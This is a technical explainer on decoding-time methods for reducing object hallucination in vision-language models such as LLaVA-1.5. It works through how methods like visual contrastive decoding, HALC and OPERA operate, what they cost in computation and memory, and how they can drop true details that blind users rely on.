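# The costs of reducing hallucination at decoding time: computation, lost detail and the trade-off with fidelity

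## What decoding-time mitigation changes and what it can cost

In research on AI language models, hallucination means content in a model's output that its input or the facts do not support. The input may be a text to summarise or a photograph to describe. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, hallucinates if it describes a fork that is not in the photograph. The definition in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also covers wrong attributes and other details, such as a blue plate described as green.

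Decoding is the stage at which software turns a model's scores for possible next words into actual words. Decoding-time mitigation changes that stage, or the computation that feeds it, to reduce unsupported claims in the output. The trained model stays the same, since changing the decoding strategy does not alter any trainable parameters, according to *Text generation strategies*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library. Engineers therefore don't have to collect training data or pay for a training run, and they can switch the method off. Its drawbacks, which can include extra computation and lost detail, arise each time the model answers.

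### From a photograph to a sentence

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a plate of broccoli and asks for a description. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023 that many experiments on this subject still use. It has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting network, and a language model. The software first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder then divides it into a 24 by 24 grid and produces one list of numbers for each square, which makes 576 visual tokens, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) explains. A token is the unit a language model works in, which is a word or part of a word in text and a square of the picture here.

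Other models use different numbers of visual tokens. LLaVA-NeXT splits a large image into several views and can produce 2,880 tokens. InternVL3.5 merges neighbouring squares and uses 256 tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). In Qwen3-VL the number depends on image size; *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 for an image of 896 by 896 pixels. In all of these models, the image usually takes up far more tokens than a short request such as "Describe this image".

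Each run of the language model, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The first pass, the prefill, processes all the visual tokens and the words of the request together. Each later pass, called a decode step, adds one more token, so a 100-token description takes one prefill and 99 decode steps.

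Within a pass, tokens affect one another through attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions. The table of weights is called the attention map. Each layer has several maps because several "heads" do this computation in parallel. When the model predicts the next word, the map gives the weight on each square of the picture and each word already in the text.

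The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache* uses the example prompt "Time flies". The prefill stores keys and values for both words, and if the next word is "fast", the following pass processes only "fast". Without the cache, the model would process all three words again, and the repeated work would grow with every step. According to Hugging Face's *Caching*, the attention computation for one step is proportional to the length of the text with a cache, and to its square without one. The cache takes up memory for every token it holds. It is also valid only for the input that produced it, so a method that also runs the model on a blurred copy of the photograph needs a second cache.

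The last step is to choose the token. Suppose the text so far is "A plate of food with broccoli and a", and the model gives "fork" a probability of 40%, "carrot" 35% and "spoon" 10% (invented figures). Greedy search always takes the most likely token, so it writes "fork" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "fork" in about four runs out of ten, though software often discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. It can therefore find a good sentence that begins with a less likely word, but it does not guarantee the best one, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods.

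### Where the fork comes from

The broccoli example comes from a real photograph. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows it with a caption from an older type of captioning model, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the photograph contains no fork. To trace the error, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The picture model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model predicted "fork", then "spoon", then "bowl". The error therefore matched the word model's predictions much better than the picture model's. Captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors that matched the word model's predictions.

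Forks do often lie next to plates, so the guess is usually right and training doesn't remove the habit. Researchers call this habit a language prior, or co-occurrence bias when it involves objects that tend to appear together.

LLaVA-1.5 has the same weakness. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested its larger version with and without a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs, and it produced the word "seven" in both cases. They also asked the smaller version yes-or-no questions about objects and compared its token probabilities with those its language model produced from the text alone. The two sets of probabilities differed more when the answer was right (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.20) than when it was wrong (0.46), so the picture had made less difference to the wrong answers.

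Ren and colleagues also test the vision encoder by itself. On the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, the encoder judged correctly in 83% of cases whether the object was there, and they conclude that the errors come mainly from the language model. The 83% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. They also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%, and if "present" is the positive answer, as is usual, the object was present in about 82% of the questions. Always answering "present" would have scored almost as well as the encoder did. By the same arithmetic, the encoder was wrong about most of the absent objects, which is the case that matters for the fork. The comparison of probabilities is better evidence for the language prior, and it doesn't rule out that the encoder is partly at fault.

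Long answers make hallucination worse. Zheng and colleagues found that models mention absent objects more often towards the end of a description. When they cropped the images to about a third of their area, or added two sentences of true description to the request, the errors came earlier. They attribute this to the model continuing to produce text after it has described what it can recognise, and adding objects that are likely to appear with those it has already named.

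How often newer models hallucinate objects depends on what they are asked to do. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had nine models describe 200 images and found very few hallucinations in the recent ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. But they asked for a single sentence and told the models to leave out objects that do not help to explain the scene, which left little opportunity to mention an object that wasn't there. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, instead erased one member of a familiar pair, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked about the missing part, sometimes with leading questions such as what the wheels were made of. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of these questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct 64.5%, compared with 47.0% for the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the object-existence questions in *Unified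 Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had hallucination rates of 14.5% and 22.0%. Such benchmarks collect awkward cases, so their rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary caption is wrong.

### How the methods intervene

Huang's *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 116 works by the stage at which their methods act in producing an answer. Four families of methods matter most for image description.

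Contrastive decoding compares a normal run with a deliberately weakened one and favours tokens that score better in the normal run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) distorts the image in the weakened run, while NoLan leaves it out. With the plate of broccoli, the comparison favours "carrot" if its score drops without the picture and the score for "fork" stays about the same. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that if the false word's score drops more than the true word's, the method strengthens the error.

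A second family of methods works on attention. OPERA looks for text that relies too heavily on a few earlier words, and can go back and generate that text again. PAI increases attention to the image.

Steering methods change the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Engineers compute a direction in advance from the difference between the activations for contrasting inputs, then add it while the model runs. This can avoid running the model twice for every token. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that adding the same direction at every position can make an early mistake worse, though the paper is promoting a rival method that acts during the prefill.

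Other methods use an outside model. CLIP-guided decoding steers the choice of words with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image. How the software uses the outside model's output matters a good deal. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested current models on objects with an essential part removed and gave them the output of a simulated perfect detector, which confirmed that the part was gone. Performance still fell short of what the paper describes as acceptable, so giving a model a correct report evidently does not guarantee that its next word will agree with the report.

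Retraining reduces the same errors by changing the model's parameters, for instance with cleaner data or examples of preferred answers. The extra work is done before the model is deployed, and generating each token can then take no more computation than before. Post-hoc correction edits the finished answer instead. Woodpecker, for example, extracts the concepts in a draft, checks them against the image and rewrites the faulty claims with the help of outside language models. It has to wait for the draft, whereas a decoding method can stop a wrong word such as "fork" before the rest of the sentence builds on it. Papers use the term "post-hoc" differently, so readers may need to check what each one means by it. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) applies it to contrastive decoding as well as Woodpecker.

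### Who pays for it

The first drawback is extra computation. *CRoPS* (2026), which proposes a contrastive method of that name, reports 215 seconds for a test run with plain sampling, 550 with VCD, 652 with CRoPS and 1,947 with OPERA. At these ratios, a description that takes four seconds with plain sampling would take about twelve with CRoPS and 36 with OPERA. The ratios will differ on other hardware and software. A company that processes a photo archive overnight may accept the extra machine time. A live service has to make its users wait or buy more hardware, and an answer that comes half a minute late is useless to someone pointing a phone at a street crossing.

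Some methods also burden the developer by requiring access to the model's internals. Huang's comparison of representative methods lists what each one requires. Some methods that revise a finished draft need only the text that a commercial interface returns, but contrastive methods need the token scores, and steering needs access to the activations. A developer who rents a closed model usually gets neither the full scores nor the activations, and so has to run an open model instead, which requires staff and machines. Even then, the attention maps may be unavailable, because the fastest attention software never stores them.

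Mitigation can also remove true details. A model's tendency to associate forks with plates can make it mention a fork that isn't there, but it also helps the model name a real fork that is small or half hidden. A method that weakens this tendency can remove both the false mention and the true one. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) counts the failure to mention a visible object as a form of hallucination, which it calls "omission" to distinguish it from "fabrication". Most work on mitigation uses "hallucination" only for fabrication, so a method can score well on hallucination while its descriptions become less detailed.

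Blind and low-vision people feel this cost most directly, because they use image descriptions in place of looking. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 of them for two weeks as they used an application built on GPT-4o. The initial descriptions had a mean accuracy of 2.9 out of 3, but the application answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some small errors were dangerous, such as giving a 100 mg medicine dose as 200 mg. Participants still rated the application as trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

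The risk of stating a wrong dose is a strong argument for mitigation, but a system that leaves the dose out also fails the people who asked for it. Rohrbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more of the scene, while others preferred captions that were correct in what they mentioned. Neither group can check a caption against the picture. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that visually impaired people often retake the photograph from another angle, use their other senses, or put the same image through several applications and look for contradictions. These checks can expose an invented object, but they are much less likely to reveal a real object that every description leaves out.

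## Counting the extra passes through the model

A reader can estimate the computation a mitigation method adds by checking its description for how many times it runs the model and how many tokens each run processes. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is a good place to start because many later methods are variations on it.

### Visual contrastive decoding, step by step

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, gave models a picture of a black banana among other fruit and added more and more random noise to it. As the noise grew, the probability of "black" fell and the models preferred "yellow" or "green", the usual colours of bananas. A noisy picture therefore brings out the language prior, and VCD subtracts what the noisy picture brings out. For the photograph of broccoli it works like this:

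1. The software copies the photograph and adds noise to the copy.
2. The vision encoder processes both pictures, and the language model runs a prefill for each.
3. At every step, both runs produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the software combines the two.
4. The software discards tokens that the normal run considers too unlikely, turns the remaining scores into probabilities and picks a token.
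5. It adds that token to both runs, so the noisy run continues the same sentence instead of writing its own.

The formula in the third step is:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × weakened logit

The number α sets the strength of the contrast. At α = 0 the method has no effect. Leng and colleagues use α = 1 by default, which doubles the normal logit and subtracts the weakened one. This gives each token a value proportional to the square of its normal probability, divided by its weakened probability.

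Suppose again that the normal run gives "fork" 40%, "carrot" 35% and "spoon" 10%, and that the noisy run gives them 45%, 15% and 12%. The formula yields 0.36 for "fork", 0.82 for "carrot" and 0.08 for "spoon". If these were the only candidates, their new probabilities would be 28%, 65% and 7%, and greedy search would write "carrot" instead of "fork".

The same arithmetic can favour a nonsensical token. If "accordion" had a probability of 0.1% in the normal run and 0.0001% in the noisy one, its value would be 1.0 and it would rank above "carrot". The plausibility constraint prevents this by keeping only tokens whose probability in the normal run is at least β times that of the most likely token. With the default β = 0.1 and "fork" at 40%, the cut-off is 4%, so "accordion" is removed and the other three tokens stay.

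The constraint adds almost no computation, because it uses probabilities already produced by the normal run, but it affects the results considerably. In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 with random sampling on yes-or-no questions about objects that often appear together. VCD's accuracy was 80.9% with the constraint but 76.2% without it, lower than the 78.7% from ordinary sampling. In their CONCOR tests, Chen and colleagues also found fewer hallucinated objects in captions with the constraint on. Some researchers doubt that the contrast itself contributes much.

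The constraint also makes some of the second run's work useless. If the most likely token has a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so only one candidate remains. VCD still runs the noisy branch for that step, but the contrast cannot change the choice.

### Other ways to weaken the second run

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe VCD and two other methods with one formula and note that the methods differ only in how they produce the weakened run. This difference affects the amount of computation because it determines how many tokens the second run has to process.

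*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs the model a second time on the same image, with a misleading role such as "You are a confused object detector" placed before the request. The added words make the second run slightly longer than the normal one. How much of the image processing it can reuse depends on the model. InstructBLIP, one of the models they tested, contains a Q-Former, a small network that selects image features according to the instruction, so it has to run again when the instruction changes. In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens do not depend on the instruction, so they can be reused. If the image comes before the misleading words in the prompt, its cached keys and values can be reused too, because they depend only on the tokens before them.

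Wang and colleagues also write the formula differently, as the normal logit minus λ times the weakened logit. Dividing the VCD formula by 1 + α shows that λ corresponds to α / (1 + α). An α of 1 therefore ranks tokens in the same order as a λ of 0.5, so readers need to convert strength settings before comparing them across papers.

M3ID, from Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, leaves the image out of the second run. If a prompt has 576 visual tokens and 124 text tokens, the second prefill covers only the 124 text tokens, but each new token still needs a second decode step. M3ID also strengthens the contrast as the text gets longer, because Favero and colleagues found that the image influences later tokens less. In the settings that worked best on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the weight on the difference between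 the two runs is about 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 50 and 6.4 after 100. The method applies this correction only when the most likely token has a probability below a threshold (30% in those settings). The threshold doesn't save time, because the published algorithm computes both runs before checking it.

Self-introspective decoding (SID), developed by Huo and colleagues, weakens the second run partway through the model. In LLaVA-1.5, both runs are the same for the first three layers. The second run then keeps only the 10% of visual tokens that receive the least attention, about 58 out of 576, and continues through the remaining layers. Huo and colleagues choose these tokens because they want the weakened run to make errors that fit the scene, whereas a noisy picture may produce unrelated ones. Selecting the tokens requires access to attention maps.

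Bendre and colleagues point out that SID takes less computation than a full second run because it repeats only the later layers, over a much shorter sequence. Most of this reduction comes during prefill. In a decode step, each layer processes one new token whether the image has 58 tokens or 576, and SID's second run still passes through 29 of the model's 32 layers.

Some methods use more than one weakened run. *CRoPS* combines a run like SID's with another that lacks both the visual tokens and the most important words of the prompt and the text so far. Including the normal run, it has three branches, meaning runs of the model that the software has to extend with each new token.

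### Methods that add new pictures

HALC (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rechecks only words that could name an object, an attribute or a relationship, instead of running a second branch all the time. After the model writes a word, a small program identifies its part of speech. If the word needs rechecking, an outside detector finds the part of the picture that best matches it. HALC then takes four crops around that part, each 1.6 times as wide and high as the one before, and runs the vision-language model on all four. It contrasts the resulting predictions in pairs, and another outside model, BLIP, scores how well the candidate texts match the full picture. HALC can also keep several partial sentences at once, as beam search does, and its running time grows in proportion to their number.

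Chen and colleagues estimate that HALC takes 2.4 times as long as greedy search. They assume that it rechecks 35% of the words and that each of the four crops takes one decode step, so the extra work is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 steps per word. They expect a factor of only 1.35 if the four crops run in parallel. Both the 35% and the one step per crop look too low. The 35% leaves out prepositions, which HALC also rechecks. In the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", four of the nine words are nouns and two are prepositions, so HALC would recheck six. The assumption of one step per crop matters more. The model has no cached keys and values for a new crop, so each crop needs its own pass through the vision encoder and its own prefill over the visual tokens, the request and the text so far. A prefill takes much longer than a decode step.

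*CoFi-Dec* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) goes further by generating new pictures. The method makes a coarse version of the photograph from low-resolution patches and a fine version from detailed crops, and the model drafts an answer for each version and for the original. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, turns the coarse and fine drafts into two synthetic pictures. The model then writes the final answer with three branches, one for the original photograph and one for each synthetic picture. At each step, the software merges the three sets of probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem to find the distribution with the lowest total distance to all three.

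If the drafts are as long as the final answer, CoFi-Dec processes about six times as many tokens as the answer contains. The stages also have to run in sequence, because the synthetic pictures depend on finished drafts and the final answer depends on the pictures. Cao and colleagues use an older version of Stable Diffusion by default because it generates images much faster, although a newer one gave slightly better results.

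The table lists what each method adds to ordinary decoding.

| Method | Extra work before the first token of the answer | Extra work for each later token |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | Encoding and prefill for a noisy picture | One decode step |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | Prefill with a misleading instruction | One decode step |
| M3ID | Prefill of the text only | One decode step |
| SID | Prefill of the later layers with few visual tokens | One decode step through the later layers |
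| CRoPS | Two shortened prefills | Two decode steps |
| HALC | A recheck if the first word calls for one | Four crops with a prefill each, plus outside models, for rechecked words only |
| CoFi-Dec | Three drafts, two synthetic pictures and two prefills | Two decode steps and the merging of three predictions |

### From passes to seconds and megabytes

Leng and colleagues describe VCD's overhead as minimal compared with methods that need training or outside tools. Huo and colleagues write that contrastive methods inevitably double the cost of running the model. A simple formula helps to judge between them:

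time = branches × (prefill time + (output tokens − 1) × decode-step time)

The formula subtracts one because the prefill already yields the first token. It assumes that the branches run one after another and are equally long. If their lengths differ, the total is the sum of the branches' separate times plus the time for any outside model.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 700 tokens including the picture, and an answer of 128 tokens, the prefill takes about 9.8 trillion operations and the 127 decode steps together take about 1.8 trillion. The prefill is thus most of the arithmetic, and VCD doubles the total from 11.6 to 23.2 trillion.

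The time an answer takes also depends on how fast the GPU can read the model's parameters from its memory. At 16 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, and the GPU reads all of them in every pass. On a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations and reads 1,000 GB per second, with no other delays, prefill takes about 0.1 seconds. The GPU reads the parameters only once for all 700 tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. A decode step needs only 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic, but reading the parameters takes 14 milliseconds and reading the KV cache another 0.4. The 127 decode steps therefore take about 1.8 seconds, which is nearly all of the 1.9 seconds needed for the whole answer.

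The answer takes about 3.9 seconds when VCD runs its two branches in turn. M3ID's second branch has no picture, but its answer would still take about 3.7 seconds, because a shorter prompt saves little when decoding takes most of the time. For a one-word answer, almost all the time goes into the prefill, so VCD still doubles the total time, while M3ID adds less than a fifth. Huo and colleagues measured a similar difference on yes-or-no questions, where answers are only a few tokens long, with VCD taking 1.8 times the normal time and SID 1.35 times.

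The example also shows how much HALC's own estimate leaves out. If HALC rechecks 35% of 128 tokens with four crops each, it needs about 180 extra prefills. At 0.1 seconds each, these add 18 seconds, so the answer takes around ten times as long as normal, not counting the detector's time. Running the four crops in parallel on the same GPU would not help much, because arithmetic already limits prefill speed.

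These figures assume an ideal machine, and real runs can take longer. In the timings from *CRoPS* quoted earlier, VCD took about 2.6 times as long as plain sampling, although its two branches should only double the time. Longer answers or slower code might explain the difference.

The second branch also needs memory for its own KV cache. LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, and in each layer the key and the value of a token are lists of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache needs:

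32 layers × 2 lists × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MiB per token

The 700 prompt tokens therefore take up 350 MiB, and the cache grows to about 414 MiB by the end of the answer. VCD needs the same amount again for the noisy picture. M3ID's second cache is much smaller, starting at 62 MiB for 124 text tokens. Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, so their caches are smaller and the calculation must use a smaller width.

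The cache is only part of the extra memory. When Huo and colleagues measured peak memory on LLaVA-1.5, VCD used 1,080 MB more than normal decoding, about three times the cache estimate. Peak memory includes temporary results that are not in the estimate, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. SID used only 94 MB more than normal decoding, which is consistent with its much shorter second run.

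### Why two branches need not take twice as long

A GPU that serves one person spends most of each decode step reading parameters, and both branches use the same ones. If the software batches the two branches, the GPU reads the parameters only once. Favero and colleagues suggest doing this for M3ID, with the visual tokens masked in one of the two copies, to avoid the extra time, though this uses more memory. A simple implementation would still reserve space for the masked tokens, so M3ID would lose the advantage of its small second cache.

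On the ideal GPU, a decode step with two batched VCD branches takes 14.8 milliseconds instead of 14.4, because only reading the second cache adds time. The prefill still takes twice as long. The whole answer takes about 2.1 seconds, 8% more than normal, compared with 100% more when the branches run in turn. These figures are calculations from the hardware's limits, not measurements, but they explain how a method can double the arithmetic and add little to the waiting time. A reported slowdown therefore depends partly on whether the researchers batched the branches.

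Even with batching, CoFi-Dec cannot start its final answer until its drafts are finished. Batching does not help with HALC's prefills either, as the example above shows.

The saving shrinks when many people use the same GPU. A busy server already puts their requests into one batch, so it reads the parameters once for everybody, with or without mitigation. But each branch still has to read its own cache, which can't be shared between different pictures. With 32 people, a decode step on the ideal GPU takes about 27 milliseconds normally and 40 with VCD, an increase of nearly 50%. With 64 people the increase is about 65%, and it approaches 100% as the number grows. The prefill work doubles however many people there are, and on a busy server the extra work takes GPU time from other users.

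Memory can set a limit even sooner. An 80 GB GPU has about 66 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for the caches of roughly 150 descriptions like the one in the example. VCD needs two caches per description, so the same GPU has room for only about 75 descriptions.

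## The cost of reading attention maps

OPERA, SID and similar methods read the model's attention weights, which usually requires slower code that uses more memory, even when they do very little arithmetic with the weights. Counting forward passes leaves out this extra time and memory.

### How fast attention software avoids the map

For each head, ordinary attention code writes the table of query–key scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to turn each row into weights that add up to one, writes the weights, and reads them again to compute a weighted average of the values. According to *Attention backends* in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, this basic version scales poorly because it stores the full table.

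A fused attention kernel is a GPU program that carries out all the stages of attention together. FlashAttention, the best-known one, splits the keys and values into blocks that fit into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory. For each query, it keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and a running sum of the values weighted by those scores. It updates both with every block and divides the weighted sum by the total at the end. The result is the same as with ordinary code, apart from rounding.

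Suppose the exponentiated scores in the first block add up to 6, and one square of the picture contributes 3. Its weight seems to be 50%, but the second block adds 4, so the true weight is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The correct weights can be calculated only after the last block, and by then the kernel has discarded the scores from the earlier ones. It doesn't need the individual weights, because the running mix already contains their effect.

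### The size of the map

With 16-bit numbers, the map for one layer takes up:

heads × queries × keys × 2 bytes

During prefill, every prompt token has both a query and a key, so the size of the attention maps grows with the square of the prompt length. In a decode step, only the new token has a query, which adds one row per head. The table gives the sizes for a model with 32 heads and 32 layers. Its second line corresponds to LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880 visual tokens plus 124 text tokens.

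| Tokens | One new row per head, one layer | Whole map, one layer | Whole map, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 45 KB | 31 MB | 1.0 GB |
| 3,004 | 192 KB | 578 MB | 18 GB |
| 4,096 | 262 KB | 1.1 GB | 34 GB |
| 10,000 | 640 KB | 6.4 GB | 205 GB |

Software that discards each layer's attention map before starting on the next layer needs memory for only one map at a time. Requesting all attention weights keeps every layer's map in memory until the pass ends. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, calculate that this would take 152 GiB for Qwen3-8B, a text model with 36 layers, on an input of 8,400 tokens, which is more than the 94 GB on their GPU.

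Figures for LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 visual tokens, therefore understate the memory needed to read attention maps on many newer models. Qwen3-VL uses 784 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels, or one token per square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that rate, an image twice as wide and twice as high takes 3,136 tokens, and the part of the map that covers the image grows sixteenfold. With 32 heads, that part grows from 39 MB to 629 MB per layer. InternVL3.5, which uses 256 tokens for a single view, would need only 4 MB for the same part.

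Sharing keys and values between heads shrinks the KV cache but not the attention map. Qwen3-8B's 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, but each head still has its own attention weights.

During prefill, ordinary code writes each layer's table to main memory at least twice and reads it at least twice. On the ideal GPU used earlier, this adds an estimated 4 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond prefill at 700 tokens. At 4,096 tokens it adds about 137 milliseconds to a prefill of roughly 570 milliseconds, or 24%. Memory will probably run out before the delay becomes unacceptable.

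At each decode step, a layer of LLaVA-1.5 reads 16,384 bytes of keys and values for every earlier token, while the attention weights for that token take up 64 bytes across all 32 heads. Saving the new row of weights therefore adds less than 1% to the data the GPU moves. If a method that needs only these rows makes decoding much slower, the surrounding software is probably the cause.

### What the software returns

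Models in the Transformers library return attention weights only when the user asks for them, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*. The library offers several versions of the attention code. The default passes the computation to PyTorch, which selects the fastest available kernel on Nvidia GPUs, while the basic version, called "eager", stores the attention map.

When a user asks for the attention weights while a fast version of attention is active, the result has depended on the model and the release. In January 2025, gante (2025), a contributor to Transformers, described the library as falling back to eager attention, and proposed that it do so without a warning when the user compiles the model. The code for one audio model, *modeling audio*, logs a warning that its FlashAttention version does not support the request, then calculates the weights separately. If the fallback is silent,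 anyone timing a method may not notice that the measured overhead includes the slower attention code, because the settings do not show the change.

Engineers can reduce this overhead. The Transformers library lets them switch attention implementations without reloading the model, so in principle they could run the prefill with a fused kernel and use eager attention only for the decode steps. They can also keep the vision encoder on a fast implementation while the language model uses a slower one, or write their own attention function that returns only the weights they need, such as those on the last 20 tokens. These methods take more work than setting one option, and research code written for a single experiment often omits them.

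Companies with many users typically run a dedicated serving program instead. In the source code of vLLM, a widely used open-source example, the attention layer stores the keys and values, computes attention and returns only the resulting mix of values, with no option to return the weights. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that the current version of vLLM supports neither reading nor changing attention or activations, which also rules out most steering methods.

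Their plug-in, developed at IBM, adds some of this access. It can change activations while the model runs, which makes steering possible. It also saves the queries and keys of selected heads and recalculates their attention weights after the pass. One sample configuration limits the data by selecting 41 heads and saving only the last token's query. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown as small but give no figure, and they warn that capturing too many internal values can make the server much less usable.

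Part of the difficulty is how GPUs receive instructions. Generating one token involves many very short GPU programs, and launching them one at a time can take up a significant part of the total time. Servers therefore record the whole sequence as a CUDA graph and launch it in one go. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting up such servers faster, reports that decoding is noticeably slower without CUDA graphs. Custom Python code attached to a layer normally runs only with the graphs switched off, so a method that uses it can slow every step, even before adding the time for its own calculations. The IBM plug-in avoids this by default because it records its operations as part of the graph.

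Another plug-in, glassbox, calculates summaries of attention, such as how strongly a head concentrates on a single pattern. It lets the normal kernel finish, then works from the queries and stored keys without building the attention map (vLLM, 2026). In the sample settings it does this every 32 or 64 decode steps, which may be enough to monitor a server, but OPERA needs the weights at every step. The vLLM post leaves measurements of the overhead for later.

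Even if a server calculated full attention maps, they would be hard to send. vLLM can export activations, which come to 268 MB for 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B. Its developers consider that impractical to include in a response. A single layer's attention map at that length takes up about 4.3 GB.

Volodichev and colleagues note that customers of a proprietary model may have no access to its parameters or its attention maps. In that case, only the provider could apply a method like OPERA.

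### OPERA step by step

OPERA uses only a small part of the attention map but needs a lot of other computation. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked at attention among the tokens that a model had already generated. They noticed that many tokens in a row sometimes put a lot of weight on the same earlier token, often a full stop or a quotation mark. This pattern appears in the map as a bright vertical stripe. They call the earlier token a summary token because they hypothesize that it collects information from the preceding text. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of such a stripe, which they attribute to the model relying on the summary and neglecting the picture.

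They also found more hallucinated objects in text that followed more summary tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because later text always has more summary tokens before it, and Zheng and colleagues found that hallucination rises towards the end of a description anyway.

The method builds on beam search:

1. The software keeps five partial descriptions, called beams. For each one it takes the five most likely next tokens, which makes 25 candidates.
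2. For each candidate, it takes the attention weights among the most recently generated tokens. This window leaves out the image and the request. Where the heads differ, it uses the largest weight, and it then rescales the results.
3. It multiplies every weight by 50. For each token in the window, it then multiplies together all the scaled weights that this token receives, from its own row down to the candidate's.
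4. It takes the largest of these products as the penalty and subtracts it from the candidate's logit. Beam search then ranks the candidates by the corrected scores.
5. If the largest product has pointed to the same token at least 15 times in recent steps, the software goes back to that token, deletes everything after it and continues with a different word.

As a formula, with c standing for a token in the window and i for each token from c to the candidate, the penalty is:

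penalty = largest value over c of the product over i of (50 × weight of token i on token c)

Multiplied by 50, a weight above 2% becomes a number above 1 and increases the product, while a smaller weight reduces it. Suppose the model has written "A plate of food with broccoli." and two more words, and that the full stop and both words put 4% of their weight on the full stop. If the candidate "fork" also puts 4% on it, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If "carrot" puts only 1% on it, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 4. Assuming that no other column has a larger product, the logit of "carrot" rises by 12 relative to that of "fork", which multiplies the odds of "carrot" over "fork" by about 160,000. A small difference in attention can therefore outweigh the model's original preference.

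The product also grows exponentially with the length of the stripe. For ten tokens at 4%, it is 1,024. This may be why the results changed little when Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty from a tenth of the default to ten times the default.

The software needs the rollback because a stripe becomes visible only after several tokens have followed the summary token. By then, all five beams may contain the same invented object, and reordering them would not help. To prevent endless loops, the software can return to the same position at most five times before it goes back one token further. Otherwise, it cannot go back beyond an earlier rollback point.

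### Separating OPERA's costs

Attention access is, in principle, the smallest of these overheads. A window of 100 tokens, with 32 heads, needs only 0.64 MB per layer. Memory use becomes large if the software gets this window by retrieving every attention weight in every layer. If it also copies the prompt for each beam before the prefill, as beam search often does, the maps for a 700-token prompt take up 5 GB. For a 4,096-token prompt they would take up 172 GB, which is more than two 80 GB GPUs can hold, even though OPERA uses none of the weights calculated in the prefill.

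The beams would take the same time and memory in any beam search. Batched on the ideal GPU, five beams take about 16 milliseconds per step, compared with 14.4 for one, but they need more memory. Five complete caches for the earlier example take up about 2 GiB, or about 0.65 GiB if the beams share the prompt's cache.

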